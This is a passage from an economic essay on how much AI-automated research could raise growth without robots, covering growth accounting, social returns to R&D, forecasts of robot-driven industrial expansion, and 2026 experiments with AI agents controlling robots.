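Economists can instead credit technology with the investment it causes. TFP's contribution then rises by half, since a 1 percent rise in TFP eventually raises output by 1.5 percent. Capital counts separately only to the extent that it grows faster than output. It did so by about 0.4 percent a year, which adds 0.4 × ½, or 0.2 percentage points, to annual growth. The table applies this method to the bureau's figures for 1987 to 2024.

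| Source of labour productivity growth | Standard accounting (points a year) | Crediting technology with the investment it causes |
|---|---|---|
| Research, public and private | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Other TFP growth | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| More educated and experienced workers | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Capital | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.0 (with rounding) | 2.0 |

Research now accounts for 30 percent of labour productivity growth, or nearly 40 percent with the direct returns included. If research produced all TFP growth, as Bloom and colleagues assume when they estimate β, it would account for about two-thirds of labour productivity growth.

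Both columns are correct. The right-hand column is the better guide to the eventual effect of faster research, and the left-hand column is closer to the effect in the first few years, before anyone has built the extra machines.

Erdil and Barnett also point out that American firms spend about five times as much on capital as on research, which roughly matches the ratio of the two contributions to growth in their accounts. But a firm chooses its research budget by what it expects to earn, and most of the benefit goes to others. The match is therefore weak evidence of what research is worth to the whole economy, and Erdil and Barnett accept that such spillovers could make research look less important than it is.

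### Ideas from abroad and learning on the job

Some of the "other TFP growth" in the table may come from foreign research. Charles Jones notes that Luxembourg and Singapore do not grow only through the ideas of their own researchers. The United States does far more research than either, but its factories also use German machine tools and Japanese production methods. The bureau's estimate covers only privately financed American research, and Sveikauskas says that most studies miss international effects. Counting foreign research would raise the share of growth attributed to research, and AI could speed up research in any country.

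Other sources of TFP growth have little to do with research. Although Jones believes that ideas drive all growth in the long run, he attributes about a quarter of American growth in recent decades to rising education, and some of the rest to better matching of people to jobs.

Learning is harder to classify. A firm that buys computers also has to train its staff and reorganize their work, and it rarely records this as investment. Sveikauskas cites a study in which financial markets valued each dollar of a firm's computers at about ten dollars. The researchers thought the difference reflected this unrecorded work. AI could do part of it, such as redesigning a workflow or writing a training manual. But the cotton mill that raised its output per hour for 20 years with no new equipment did so because its workers gained practice making cloth, which more research would not have given them.

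### What a dollar of research returns

A small share of growth can still mean a large return, because countries spend so little on research. In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Jones and Summers (2022) (Benjamin Jones and the Harvard economist Lawrence Summers) imagine that the United States stops all research for one year and then carries on as before. It saves that year's research spending, x, out of income y. But every later discovery arrives a year late, so output is lower by one year's growth, g, in every future year. If people discount the future at a rate r, the benefit of each dollar of research is

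(g / r) ÷ (x / y)

With growth of 1.8 percent, research spending of 2.7 percent of GDP and a discount rate of 5 percent, each dollar spent on research returns about $13. Dividing the growth rate by research spending's share of GDP gives a rate of return of 67 percent a year.

This baseline assumes that research causes all growth. With Erdil and Barnett's 0.4 points, the same formula gives about $3 per dollar and a return of 15 percent a year. With the 0.6 points in the right-hand column, it gives about $4.40, before subtracting the cost of the extra machines. Jones and Summers also correct for slow adoption, new capital and learning by doing. According to ITIF (2020), their low estimate after allowing for capital and learning is $4, and the high end of their range is $20. Other corrections raise the figure, because GDP misses most of the value of longer lives and many product improvements,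 and other countries use American ideas too.

Studies of firms and industries also find high returns. Sveikauskas's review puts the return on private research at 25 percent a year for the firm that does it and 65 percent for society. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate 140 to 210 percent for civilian government research. If all private research, about 2 percent of GDP, returned 65 percent, it would add 1.3 percentage points a year to growth, minus the loss from old knowledge going out of use. That is several times the bureau's estimate, so 20 percent may well be too low.

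But estimates like these can overstate what additional research would achieve. Firms do more research in fields where progress is easier. Sveikauskas says nobody would expect productivity to grow as fast in lumber as in computers, even if lumber companies matched the computer industry's research budgets. Part of the measured return also comes from the trained workers, sales staff and pilot plants that turn a result into a product, and AI without robots would not supply the pilot plants.

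### Research compared with ordinary work

Erdil and Barnett argue that automating research alone would speed up growth, but that research is not the most valuable use of AI. The debate over their post mixes these two claims.

On the first, they reason that a 1 percent rise in all labour raises output by about 0.6 percent, roughly five times the effect of a 1 percent rise in research. Even if research produced all TFP growth, they say, its effect would be only half of labour's. They add that the United States spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour.

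By these numbers, the first AI workers would raise output more in research than in ordinary jobs. Suppose AI adds the equivalent of 1 percent of the American workforce. Spread across ordinary jobs, these workers would raise output by 0.6 percent. In research, they would increase the workforce by 20 percent, which would eventually raise output by a little over 2 percent if laboratories and equipment grew to match, and by about 1.5 percent if they didn't. However, an AI company would collect only a small part of the gain from research, as Erdil and Barnett point out, so it would earn more by selling AI for ordinary work.

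The ranking changes as AI becomes abundant, because each additional researcher adds less and people still have to do the bench work. If AI could do unlimited desk work, that work made up a third of GDP, and the elasticity of substitution were 0.5 throughout the economy, output would rise by half. It could reach 2.25 times its old level if everyone who used to do desk work moved into the remaining jobs. In research, a fourfold speed-up would eventually raise technology by 56 percent if research causes all TFP growth.

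If research causes only half of TFP growth, the gain is smaller still. Past increases in research effort would then have produced half as much progress, which implies a β of about 6.2 instead of 3.1, and the fourfold speed-up would raise technology by only 25 percent. Erdil and Barnett's ranking therefore probably holds without robots, though that depends on how much of GDP is desk work.

Critics replied with reasons to expect AI to transform research first. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them pays even while AI is expensive to run. Research, unlike surgery, can benefit from a system that is occasionally brilliant and often wrong. Regulators restrict research less than many professions, and AI companies know the work and have records of it to train on. The 2026 figures from Anthropic and OpenAI support these critics on AI research, where AI already writes most of the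 code at one company, but they are much weaker evidence about laboratory sciences like medicine.

Another reply was that the post leaves out the feedback loop from automating chip design, though without robots that loop would raise GDP mainly through general research.

Critics also objected that GDP is the wrong measure, because a cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than it would add to output. This is a good reason not to rank the uses of AI by GDP, but it doesn't affect how fast the economy would grow. Some thought past automation of research is a poor guide to the effects of AI, because scientists still take decades to train and can concentrate for only a few hours a day. AI could remove those limits from desk work, but they would still apply to technicians.

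Barnett answered that he was claiming only that technological progress also depends on infrastructure, tools and the labour of people who are not researchers. He does not think progress matters less than other sources of value. Automating the labour of non-researchers would speed up progress too, but without robots, people would still do much of that work.

### What automating research alone would add

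Erdil and Barnett concede that fully automating R&D, and nothing else, would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they don't show a calculation or say how long the faster growth would last. Full automation includes bench work, so their estimate covers more than AI could do without robots.

Their own accounting gives a rough estimate for the narrower case. The table shows how much faster TFP would grow at first if research sped up, from a baseline of 0.8 percent a year.

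| Speed-up in research | If research causes half of TFP growth | If research causes all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.44 times (AI takes over no human tasks) | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| 4 times (AI takes over half of them) | 1.2 points | 2.4 points |
| 10 times (AI takes over nearly four-fifths) | 3.6 points | 7.2 points |

These ceilings come from Benjamin Jones's model and assume that half of the machine tasks in a laboratory don't improve. Extra capital could eventually add half as much again to output. Growth could therefore rise by a few percentage points without robots, but only if AI takes over most of what researchers and their technicians now do, or if research causes nearly all TFP growth.

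The gain would also fade as ideas get harder to find. If research causes half of TFP growth, a one-time fourfold speedup in research would raise its contribution from 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points a year, but the contribution would fall to 0.8 points after about 16 years. To keep it at 1.6 points, research input would have to grow by about 10 percent a year. AI could supply the thinking, but the number of technicians and laboratories would have to keep rising too.

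## Whether automated research would invent the missing robots

Automated research would still need technicians, and capable robots could do their work. Robotics is itself a field of research, so automated researchers could work on developing such robots. If they succeeded quickly, the period of automated research without robots would be short.

The blog Second Thoughts argues that AI able to do most knowledge work would speed up progress on robot software and possibly on hardware. Once general-purpose robots seemed within reach, the prospect of enormous profits would attract heavy investment, and the robots would follow within a few years. The blog's author concedes that this is "all handwaving". Other writers have tried to quantify the argument.

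### Forethought's industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, predicts that AI will first direct human workers, then robots will replace those workers and build more robots, and eventually very small machines will do most manufacturing. Forethought expects this to start after AI has begun to automate cognitive work, and to go more slowly at first. Data on physical work are expensive to collect, and robots improve more slowly than AI chips and algorithms. A company can also run millions of copies of a new AI program at once, but would need years to build millions of humanoid robots.

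Workers directed by AI might wear cameras and microphones so that the AI could advise them on each task. Forethought guesses that better instructions could double output, better-run firms could triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again. It rounds the combined gain to about tenfold.

This gain needs no robots, but tenfold looks too high. The doubling from better instructions depends on ordinary workers reaching the level of the very best, whereas in the 2025 laboratory trial AI made beginners only about 1.4 times as likely to succeed. Forethought accepts, in a footnote to *The Industrial Explosion*, that without advanced robots AI would do much less to improve firms' equipment. Workers also need machines, so with capital's share of income at 0.35, ten times as much effective labour using the same machines would raise output only about 4.5-fold. Most of that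 increase would come from better management and extra manual workers, not from research.

The world's robots most recently took six years to double in number, but Forethought thinks they could double in roughly a year once robots can do all physical work. One calculation starts from American factories, which produce about half as much value in a year as their equipment and buildings are worth. If they made nothing but more factories, they would double in about two years, and Forethought expects AI management to cut that to a year or less. The other calculation starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000, works day and night, and does $240,000 worth of work a year. It would pay for itself in five months, but building new factories to make such robots would lengthen the doubling time to a year or more. Forethought gives "a few years" elsewhere in the same note, so the estimate is loose.

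Robots would also get cheaper as firms made more of them. Forethought expects the number of robots to grow twice as fast after every one to five doublings. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the first eightfold increase would take three years, the next 18 months and the one after that nine months. Forethought estimates that the fastest possible doubling might take days or weeks, but it bases this on how quickly fruit flies and rats multiply, which is weak evidence about factories.

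*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar initial speed with better data. Damon Binder, a researcher at the foundation Coefficient Giving, used US government tables of what each industry buys from every other. He calculated that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. Starting from today's economy, though, the first doubling would take several years, because there are few robots and few machine tools to make them with.

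### Could AI simply operate the robots we have?

Binder expects robots soon after capable AI because people already operate machines from a distance. Remote manipulators have handled radioactive material since the 1940s, and surgeons have operated by remote control. An AI that could do every remote job could therefore operate such machines too. A reader of an opposing essay, discussed below, similarly argued that people learn to control an unfamiliar robot within hours, so an AI that can't do the same isn't superhuman.

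In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts, Binder estimates how much of the work required to build more factories, machines and robots would need a robot with hands. More than half of the tasks are either unnecessary in an automated economy or could be done from a desk. Another 6 percent are operating vehicles and machines, and 8 percent are inspecting or measuring things. The remaining third involve moving about and using hands. Half of this manual work is in factories, about a third is outdoors, and the rest is repair and installation.

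Binder guesses that machines would fail at only a few percent of tasks if we had to automate everything today, mainly handling floppy cables and working by touch in places nobody can see into. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. However, he did not assess construction tasks one by one, and his list leaves out most of the physical work that limits research, such as cleaning mouse cages or nursing patients through a clinical trial, which a robot factory doesn't need.

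### Robotics as a research problem

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues the opposite, that intelligence alone can't solve robotics. Language models learned from an enormous amount of existing text, but no comparable record of physical movement exists. Google once ran an "arm farm" where robots practised tasks around the clock, but later closed it. Testing a better robot takes a physical robot, a room and time, unlike testing a better language model. Simulations help with simple tasks but are much less realistic for fine movements.

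Hardware is a separate problem. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while one advanced robot hand has 17 touch sensors and another has 94. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand. The Shadow hand, which its maker advertises as the most advanced five-fingered robot hand, can carry 4 kilograms. Electric motors are also heavy for the force they produce and work badly at small sizes. ARIA, a British research agency, is funding artificial muscles and skin-like sensors to overcome these limits. AI could propose materials and layouts for both, but someone would still have to build a sensor and test whether it survives a month of hard use.

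Automated robotics research would therefore face the same limits as automated battery research, including Benjamin Jones's ceilings.

Binder replies that robots don't need human hands. People with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable, can farm and weld, and a machine can carry a welding torch on its arm instead of gripping it. This is convincing for a new factory, where engineers can design the work around the machines, but less so for old buildings and for laboratories, where the equipment and procedures are designed for human fingers. Some laboratories could replace hand work with specialized equipment, but only for procedures worth the cost of setting it up.

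### What AI achieved with robots in 2026

Some of the best recent evidence comes from experiments in which AI agents tried to improve robots. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents up to eight real two-armed robots. People first helped the agents build a system that reset each task and checked the result. The agents then changed the robots' software without further help. The robots reached 99 percent success on tasks such as putting pins in a box and cutting a zip tie, though they could try up to eight times.

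In the same experiment, all three agents learned to nudge a T-shaped block into position in simulation, but two of the three failed on a real robot. Going from one robot to eight cut the time this task took from about five hours to two, so eight times the resources gave about 2.5 times the speed. That implies a parallelization exponent (λ) of about 0.4, though the estimate comes from a single task. Each robot also spent more time idle in the larger team, because the agents were reading each other's work.

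In October, Wang, Li and colleagues (*SEAR*, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. On five physical tasks, such as stacking blocks and putting a banana in a bowl, programs that Astra had written and practised scored 41 percent. When Astra controlled the robot live, it scored 88 percent, but a typical attempt took almost 13 minutes. The tests used only five to ten arrangements of objects per task, and robots did worse on arrangements that people had set up than on those the AI had practised with.

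Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested whether a general AI could control robots. In their simulations, models that steered a robot arm directly completed at most 5.5 percent of kitchen tasks, and none could make a humanoid robot stand up. Balancing a legged robot would require about 83 commands a second, and the models sent fewer than one. They did much better when supervising a specialized controller, and newer models generally did better than older ones. Binder expects the same division of labour, with a fast program handling the movements and a slower one deciding what to do.

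Binder's argument concerns an AI that can do all remote work, and no such AI exists yet, so this evidence doesn't refute it. The evidence does show that skill at desk work hasn't automatically carried over to robots. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), Epoch AI's February survey of the field, found that the main obstacle was getting a robot to cope with new objects and places. Robots picked items in warehouses with over 99 percent reliability, but none could assemble flat-pack furniture.

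### How many robots factories could make

Once somebody has designed a capable robot, factories still have to make it. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if funding is unlimited, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's speed into force at a joint. Current output of these gears would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

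Denain and Rivière think the world could be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 if demand exploded at the end of 2027. Their estimate leaves out AI managers and robots that help build robots, so it may be too low. The post *How quickly could robots scale up?* gives a far higher estimate of perhaps a billion a year within five years of converting existing factories. Making that many would take about 2,000 times as many planetary reducers, one of the main types of reducer, as the world makes now.

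Ten million robots a year would add little labor to the whole economy. If each worked three shifts, they would do the work of 30 million people, or 1.5 percent of two billion manual workers. But the world has only about 10 million researchers, so a year or two of production could give each of them a robot technician. If laboratories got the robots first, their labor shortage could end years before the one on building sites, though robots would not shorten the wait for a disease to progress.

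### How long growth without robots would last

The length of the period depends partly on how much AI speeds up robotics research. Suppose, for illustration, that general-purpose robots need another 20 years of research at today's pace, and that factories then need three years to produce several million a year. The table uses the earlier ceilings and assumptions about diminishing returns to show how far above its old path technology would be by then if all research sped up equally.

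| Speed-up in research | Years to invent the robots | Years until factories make millions | Gain in technology if research causes half of TFP growth | Gain if research causes all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.44 times | 14 | 17 | 2% | 5% |
| 4 times | 5 | 8 | 7% | 15% |
| 10 times | 2 | 5 | 12% | 26% |

Faster research raises technology more quickly but also leaves less time before the robots arrive. In the table's best case, technology rises by only about a quarter before then, while Binder's automated economy, once running, could double its output in a year or two. The largest economic effect of automated research may therefore be to bring robots sooner.

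In that case research automation would have caused the faster growth, but the growth would still have needed robots. Not everything the robots did would be due to automated research, either. If human researchers would have invented the same robots by 2050 and AI brought them forward to 2035, automated research would have given the economy robots 15 years sooner. Once the robots existed, growth would no longer depend on research in the same way, since Binder's automated economy could keep doubling without any new technology.

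If the robots don't arrive, the limits set by experiments and capital remain, and automated research would speed up growth only temporarily. But if AI took until the 2030s to automate research, human engineers might already have built millions of capable robots, and there would be no period of automated research without them.

### What each side would expect to see first

If Forethought and Binder are right, AI that can do most remote jobs should soon be able to learn to control an unfamiliar robot within hours and use it in places the AI has never seen. Companies would use AI to direct manual workers while they waited for robots. Binder also expects investors to bid up the prices of machinery and construction, so physical goods would become more expensive at first and factories might hire more people.

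If Inference Magazine is right, AI would get very good at designing and simulating robots while real ones improved much more slowly. Robot hands, for example, would work in demonstrations but wear out in daily use. Robotics companies would have far more designs than they could build, and their spending would shift from researchers to prototypes and test sites.

Some forecasts can be checked soon. Rintamaki, in *The One Nine Thesis*, wrote that robots could handle objects at human speed with 90 percent general reliability by the end of 2026. Three months before that deadline, the results from Wang and colleagues fall far short, at least on speed. The roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of hard tasks for robots in 2025, and Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of them within months. In January 2026 he released a harder list, which includes making a bed, hammering a nail and catching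 an egg without breaking it, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up*. Binder reported in July that this list remained undone. A robot that could do those tasks in a stranger's house, without practising there first, would be strong evidence that the period without robots will be short.
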